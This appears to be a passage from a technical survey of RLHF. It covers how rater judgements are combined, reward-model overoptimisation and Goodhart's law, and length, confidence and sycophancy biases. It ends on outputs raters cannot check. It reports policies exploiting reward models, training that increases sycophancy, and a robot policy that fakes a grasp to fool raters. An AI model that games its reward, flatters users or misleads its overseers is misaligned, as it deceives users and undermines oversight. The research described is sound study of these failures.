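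In the college example, the evidence account would justify making low-income people a larger share of raters than of users, since they know best whether the grant information helps. Coyne recommends collecting ratings for different qualities separately, each under the account that suits it. Someone then has to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne leaves open which account should apply to that decision.

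### Remedies and objections

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which give each response a range of scores. A wide range indicates that opinion on the response depends on something the model can't see. The team trained reward models on Anthropic-HH, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, without labelling which were which. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. A distributional model that judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range did so in 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was almost as good (66% against 68%).

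The range shows that judgements conflict, but not which side is right. Scoring a response by the bottom of its range gives a veto to whoever dislikes it most. That makes sense when the response explains how to build a weapon, but almost any substantive answer about abortion will offend somebody, so the policy would learn to say as little as possible about it. Also, the hidden difference in this test came from two sets of instructions, and differences between people's values may be harder to detect.

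Personalisation trains the model to suit each user or group, and it would solve the grant problem by showing the information only to students who want it. It needs data that links ratings to the people who gave them, and *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the necessary features. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests knowing a user's sex or politics is not enough. More fundamentally, people can want things that are bad for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. A model that gives all users what they want would also help someone harass a colleague. Somebody therefore has to set limits that apply to everyone, and people disagree about those limits too.

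A developer could also replace the implicit Borda count with a deliberately chosen voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit of 2.34 in their example, with or without a KL penalty. But this guarantee depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less. If all the users in the college example always choose what suits them, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would always give A, even though A's average benefit is 0.40 and B's is 0.66. Changing the rule cannot supply information about strength of preference that the comparisons lack. Coyne points out that it also cannot correct for a badly chosen panel or unclear instructions. Elections also have a short, fixed list of candidates,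 whereas a language model can produce a vast number of responses, which change as it trains.

The last option is for the developer to write down the standard it wants and have people or AI raters apply it, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. This makes it clear who is responsible for the model's behaviour. Coyne objects that it risks elitism and paternalism, because a few employees decide how a system should treat everyone who uses it. One variant, Collective Constitutional AI, has a more representative outside group choose the principles. That gives the standard a better claim to represent the public, but the group's members will also disagree, so they need a rule for combining their votes.

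## What happens when a model is optimised against the learned reward

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, however the developer combines raters' judgements. In the overoptimisation experiment described in the background section, Stiennon and colleagues kept optimising the policy until raters liked its summaries less, even though the reward model still predicted that raters would like them. At a KL divergence of 250, the summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

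The team also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger *n* means stronger selection. The team tried values of *n* up to 2,048. Summaries chosen by ROUGE, the older word-overlap formula that the learned reward replaced, peaked in quality at a smaller *n* than those chosen by a reward model, and their peak was much lower. Overoptimisation therefore affects hand-written formulas as well as learned rewards.

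People judged the summaries in these experiments. Most later studies use a second, larger reward model to judge outputs, because measuring such curves accurately takes a great many human judgements.

### Why strong selection also picks out errors

A response's score is its true reward plus the reward model's error on it. The response with the highest score therefore tends to have both a high true reward and an error in its favour. Suppose that the true rewards and the errors for one prompt are independent and both follow bell curves. When a response scores well above average, the share of its lead that is real is, on average,

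$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two vary equally, the share is half, so a response that scores 3 points above average is really only about 1.5 points better.

With errors of this kind, strong selection improves responses less than the scores suggest, but it doesn't make them worse, because a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that such errors cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worst among the responses that selection favours.

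Suppose a reward model ranks every ordinary response correctly but gives its top score to a kind of nonsense that makes up one response in 1,000. It would still rank about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of ten responses, the result is nonsense about 1% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it is nonsense about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this best-of-*n* selection because it makes high-scoring responses more probable, so the nonsense may stop being rare.

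The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, which divides it into four types. In regressional Goodhart, selection picks up random error, as in the bell-curve case. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, as in the nonsense example. In causal Goodhart, the reward model relies on something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it, so adding more of it doesn't improve the response. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates its score.

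The researchers attributed most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart. They thought their GPT-3-family models, which were far less capable than today's, were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for systems capable of them.

### An experiment with a known true reward

Gao and colleagues got round the cost of human judgements by letting a large reward model define the true reward:

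1. They took the reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" model. Its scores counted as the true reward.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model's higher-scoring response always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
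4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by PPO, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

The labels contained no random mistakes, so the proxies' errors came only from their limited size and data. The table shows the results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Responses drawn | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
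|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer won among ten responses but lost to a wrong one among 100. Results for single questions are erratic, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so even the "true" reward in this experiment was sometimes wrong.

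### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The researchers plotted the average gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

They then looked for simple curves that fitted the results and settled on

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

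Here *R* is the gain in gold score, α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce the gain. This β is not the KL coefficient in the training objective. Both α and β differ between the two methods.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* formula gives a gain of 0.8 at *d* = 1. The gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, drops back to 0.8 at *d* = 4, and reaches zero at *d* = 5. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or keeping the best of about 1,400 responses. To lose the whole gain, a developer would have to choose from about 200 billion responses. With these values, a developer using best-of-*n* could easily pass the peak but would never get near the point of total loss.

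With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice for best-of-*n*. But PPO moves the policy a little further with each step, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a long training run can go far past the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies that the gain rises infinitely steeply.

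The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies had lower values of β, so their errors reduced the gold score less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

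KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-*n* sampling with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning reaches the same score at a much higher KL divergence. When the researchers compared policies by proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with human raters, who judged best-of-*n* and PPO summaries about equally good when their average rewards were equal, even though the PPO policy had moved further.

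### What more comparisons achieve

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A reward model that gives both responses in a comparison an equal chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so new comparisons helped far more than repetition.

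The threshold may not apply elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with about 700 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models need as much data as small ones before they start to improve, but they write that some of OpenAI's other results contradicted this.

Above the threshold, each additional comparison improves the reward model less. Stiennon and colleagues found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons, each doubling of the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that rate continued, 100 times as much data would add about 7 points.

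Accuracy is only a means to a better policy, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much true reward the comparisons can yield. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL budget (the largest divergence the developer allows), and σ the standard deviation of the true rewards. The overlap factor *p* is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt, and it stands for how useful comparisons are across prompts. In their model, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

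$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

For large datasets, this is close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

The achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The researchers also prove that when both quantities are large and the pairs are well chosen, the best policy within the budget can get within a factor of about 1.4 of this ceiling.

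The logarithm appears because the best of *N* independent draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln *N*) above the average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit a particular prompt, and the most any analysis can do is find the best of those. The KL budget sets the other limit, because a policy with budget *K* can do little better than pick the best of about *e* to the power *K* responses.

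Suppose *p* is 1 and the KL budget is generous. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is σ√(2 × 9.21), or 4.29σ. With 1,000,000, it is σ√(2 × 13.82), or 5.26σ. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about 22% (21% by the exact formula). At the 50 cents to $1.40 per comparison estimated earlier, wages would rise from $5,000–$14,000 to $500,000–$1.4 million. Doubling the data from 10,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by less than 4%.

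Extra data helps more when comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another. If *p* is 0.01, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 41%, from 3.03σ to 4.29σ. But if the KL budget is the tighter limit, extra data doesn't raise the ceiling. With *p* at 1 and a budget of 8, the ceiling stays at 4σ after about the first 3,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget grow in line with ln(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

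The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- True rewards are independent and follow a single bell curve.
- The developer picks the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about how good the responses are.
- The starting policy is no more likely to give a good response than a bad one among those that suit the prompt.
- Labels are either perfect or subject only to Bradley–Terry noise, so raters have no shared bias.

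The independence assumption is the least realistic of these. It means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but a real reward model learns from features that many responses share. The formula is therefore not a strict limit for real systems, and its usefulness depends on whether real results follow the same curve.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-*n*, for *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for a straight line. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the figure for √(ln *M*) fell to around 95%. The pattern doesn't seem to require gold scores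 to follow a bell curve, because those for the four prompts they examined did not.

The results clearly show that returns diminish steeply, but they are less clear about the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln *M* fitted about as well. The fitted curves also had a freely chosen starting level, so they do not confirm the 22% figure. The experiments did not use human labels or train a policy with reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave both for future work.

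### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because it made the policy settle sooner. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and at a given distance the penalty raised only the proxy score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

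The learned reward can't show a developer when to stop training, because it keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. The developer has to collect new human judgements during training. Measuring a policy's win rate to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 1,000 comparisons, so checking ten versions would take about 10,000, which a large project can afford. These checks can catch only the faults that raters notice. The developer could also use the new judgements to retrain the reward model, which a later section covers.

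### Larger reward models and pessimistic scores

Other remedies aim to make the score itself harder to exploit, for example by using a larger reward model. Larger reward models had smaller losses in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, a larger gain than they got from doubling the data. But a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from, and it still learns any bias in the labels.

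Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two are pessimistic, because they lower a response's score when the reward models disagree about it.

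Suppose all five reward models give one response a score of 2, while another response gets four scores of 1 and a single 7. Averaging favours the second response, 2.2 to 2, because of the one inflated score. Both pessimistic methods favour the first. Taking the lowest score gives 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives 2 and −0.68.

The researchers again used a gold reward model as the true reward, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Neither pessimistic method showed any overoptimisation with best-of-*n*, even at *n* = 12,500. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Simple averaging still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

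Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. The pessimistic methods reduced it, but prevented it only when the team added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Most of the benefit came from the first four reward models in the ensemble. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data.

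Pessimism also has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, provided the data covers the right responses.

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree. The noise in Coste and colleagues' experiment was random, so each reward model could fit it a little differently. If most raters share a bias, all five reward models will learn it from the same comparisons and agree on the inflated score, so neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement will correct it. Training the members on separate data would not help if the same kind of raters supplied it. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward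 hacking".

### Whether test accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred in a set of test pairs. This measure can mislead. In the nonsense example, a reward model that was right on 99.8% of pairs still failed under strong selection.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they recorded the proxy's accuracy, optimised a policy against the proxy, and compared that policy's gain in gold score with the gain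 of a policy optimised directly against the gold model.

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean identical rankings). Reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality, which supports the researchers' description of the correlation as weak, even if the word seems harsh. The ten reward models also differed only in how many labels the team had reversed. Reward models that learned different biases from different raters might be harder to rank by accuracy.

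If errors were independent and followed a bell curve, accuracy would be enough. It would determine *s*, the real share of a high score from the formula near the start of this section:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

A reward model that is right on 65% of pairs would have a real share of about 21%, rising to 50% at 75% accuracy and 79% at 85%. But some of Wen and colleagues' results were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell however strongly the team selected. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies tested with the first gold model.

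How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the better response in each pair was among the best available and the worse one was of middling quality, probably because a heavily trained policy mostly writes good responses. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated fairly well with mathematics results for best-of-*n* (0.61), but hardly at all for PPO (0.15).

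Accuracy on ordinary test pairs can also overstate how accurate a reward model will be on the responses the policy later writes. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with raters on about 70% of pairs written by policies trained only by imitation, but on 62% of pairs from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Part of that drop came from the pairs being harder to judge, since the raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%. A developer choosing between two reward models of similar accuracy would learn more by briefly training a policy against each and having people compare the resulting policies.

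## Surface features and flattery that raters reward

Larger reward models and pessimistic ensembles do not remove biases that most raters share. This section covers biases towards length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. They affect responses that raters could in principle judge well, since anyone can notice padding and many false statements take only a minute to look up.

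### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose two responses are equally good except that one agrees with the user's opinion, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to add about 0.20 to the score of a response that agrees. The policy can earn this bonus on almost any prompt that contains an opinion. Most other ways of earning a high score are harder to reuse. For example, the policy has to find a correct proof, which helps only with the problem it solves.

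The policy that does best on the training objective multiplies the starting policy's odds of agreeing by *e* to the power 0.20/β. With the raters' preference held at 55%, a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 27% of the time when β is 0.5, 65% when β is 0.1, and 93% when β is 0.05.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula. For a given prompt, let *p* be the starting policy's probability of agreeing. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e* to the power *r*/β over its agreeing responses, and *m*₀ the same average over the others. Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

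$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

If the starting policy almost never agrees with a false claim, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so training usually changes little. When β is small, the highest scores dominate both averages, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections have a higher mean score.

When β is large, though, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average score, and they can win more than half of comparisons without having it. Suppose agreeing responses beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time but lose to the tenth 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average lead in score is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so training makes it slightly less common.

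### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias towards length in three datasets. In WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. It won 59.6% of the time among technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of artificially generated dialogue comparisons.

The reward models exaggerated these leanings. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.72 with answer length, although raters had preferred the longer answer in only slightly more than half of the comparisons. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs it learned confidently, raters had preferred the longer answer.

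Reinforcement learning then made responses longer on all three datasets. The average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the reward gain came from length alone, the team compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is rough because few responses were close enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the gain was smaller and 15% of it remained.

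The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI raters preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Any preference for length among the AI raters doesn't fully explain this result, because when the team kept the longest of eight responses from the starting policy, the responses were even longer but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target.

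Formatting is harder to study separately because headings and bullet points often accompany longer answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters whether responses broke the prompt's formatting or length requirements, which is different from asking whether raters like bullet points. As a check, they included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance but not for formatting, so a poor opinion of a response does not seem to have affected how they judged its layout. To test for the bias directly, researchers could show raters the same words with and without headings, then count headings in the model's responses before and after training to see whether it had learned the bias. Neither team did this, so their work does not measure the size of the bias.

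### Confident tone

The same check worked less well for factual errors. Raters reported more errors in the mismatched responses, even though they had been told to judge accuracy regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression of a response, which then influences their answers to specific questions.

To test the effect of tone, the team gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

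| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, and they knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' error rates was about four times as large for assertive responses as for hesitant ones.

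The crowdworkers could have caught many of these errors, since their instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. But they had little reason to spend long checking, because they earned a flat 60 pence for each pair of responses. Their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

Raters who gave only an overall score put little weight on factual errors and much more on refusals to answer. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't show whether confidence raised the quality scores or better responses sounded more confident.

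Evidence that training increases assertiveness is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters gave the models' responses similar quality scores. Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, but without reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

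### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic-HH. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features.

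Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. All else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

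Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that such results can overstate the problem, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. They had an AI rater judge how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Besides Anthropic-HH, they studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

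| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But in Chatbot Arena it was strongest for invalid claims about morality or relationships, so the study doesn't show that human ratings are generally free of bias toward undeserved agreement. Even if raters favored agreement only with valid claims, a reward model might learn to reward all agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the comparisons.

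People also seem to like flattering advice about their own lives. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. But they became less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about, perhaps partly because the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person less often.

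Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may think agreeing is kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

### Evidence that training increases sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But it was already sycophantic before this training, so human comparisons were not the only cause. Best-of-*n* sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured.

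Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-*n* sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts. Across the full set, a model became more sycophantic after further training with PPO.

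In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small bias grew during training, though the judgements came from an AI rater. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 10 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points, and it was positive for all 20 values. The team had picked the values to produce an effect, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

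The same team tested 14 released models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who invited it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The low rates show that a model can largely avoid this behaviour on such a test, but we can't tell whether better ratings made the difference without details of how developers trained the models.

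### How well corrections work

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of controlling length. One subtracted a penalty for long responses from the reward, and another used a stronger KL penalty. They also balanced the comparisons by dropping pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. Another method, random pairing, added pairs that combined a response to the prompt with a response to a different prompt. The table gives each policy's average response length in tokens and how often AI raters preferred its responses to those of a policy trained the standard way.

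| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard training | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72 (44%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Balanced comparisons | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

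No method worked on every dataset. Balancing gave the best result on Stack Exchange, where responses became shorter than before reinforcement learning and still beat those from standard training. On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's bias towards length but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, apparently because the model had learned little except length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between score and length, from 0.67 to 0.62. Random pairing roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.35, without lowering accuracy. If the AI raters favoured length, the table understates how well the shorter responses did.

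Style-controlled scoring keeps all the comparisons and estimates the effect of style separately. For length, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(q_A-q_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big)$$

Here ℓ is a response's length, γ is the estimated effect of length on raters' choices, and *q* is the remaining score, which is the only part the developer uses. Similar terms can correct for headings or bullet points. The length correction in the summarisation project had much the same purpose. If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, γ includes some of the value of that information, so this method also removes credit that a response deserves.

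A developer can also steer the reward model with a prompt. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-*n* sampling with the Claude 2 reward model then consistently produced less sycophantic responses than it did without the exchange.

They tested the limits of this approach with common misconceptions and a policy instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have chosen one about 25% of the time, because in those cases no candidate was truthful. The added exchange closed only part of this gap. Similarly, in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric experiment, rubrics that favoured the opposite values reduced inappropriate agreement to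 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with a 55% preference, λ is 0.20. This exactly cancels the bonus, so the policy would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when a response only implies it. The policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-*n* sampling.

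### When the preference is reasonable

People often have good reasons to want these features. A longer answer may explain more, headings make a long document easier to use, and a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should sound sure. Removing every preference for length or agreement would make a model worse.

One way to tell a bias from a reasonable preference is to check whether the feature raters prefer goes with real quality. Hosking and colleagues checked responses themselves and found factual errors in 18.6% of those written in complex language and 25% of those written in simple language. A rater would therefore have had some reason to trust complex language, though the samples were small. Assertive responses, however, contained more errors than hesitant ones, partly because the hesitant ones were shorter and made fewer claims.

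A developer can also check whether raters stop preferring a feature when it is unwarranted. Raters who like agreement only because it is correct should favour it when the claim is valid and not when it is invalid. Community Alignment shows roughly this pattern in the slices above, but Chatbot Arena does not. To test length the same way, a developer could compare ratings of an answer with ratings of a longer version that adds only padding.

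Neither test settles whether a model should give people flattering advice that they sincerely prefer. Cheng and colleagues' participants may have enjoyed hearing that they were right but later regretted losing a friend. Ratings collected right after people read the advice can't measure that regret, so a developer would have to ask the same people again after they had acted on the advice.

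## Work that raters cannot check

Raters could have caught many of the false statements in the previous section by spending a few more minutes on each response. In other cases, trying harder doesn't help, because raters lack the time, the skill or a clear view of what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a summary of work by Christiano and colleagues, describes an early example. People compared video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to grasp it.

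The policy could have learned the false grasp without any intent to deceive. If some early movements happen to line the hand up with the object, raters who can't judge depth in a flat image will prefer those clips, and training will make the movements more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. But they first had to notice that the grasp was false, and such errors are harder to notice when the output is an argument about a long document or a few hundred lines of code.

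### An experiment with time-limited raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, using two tasks with known right answers.

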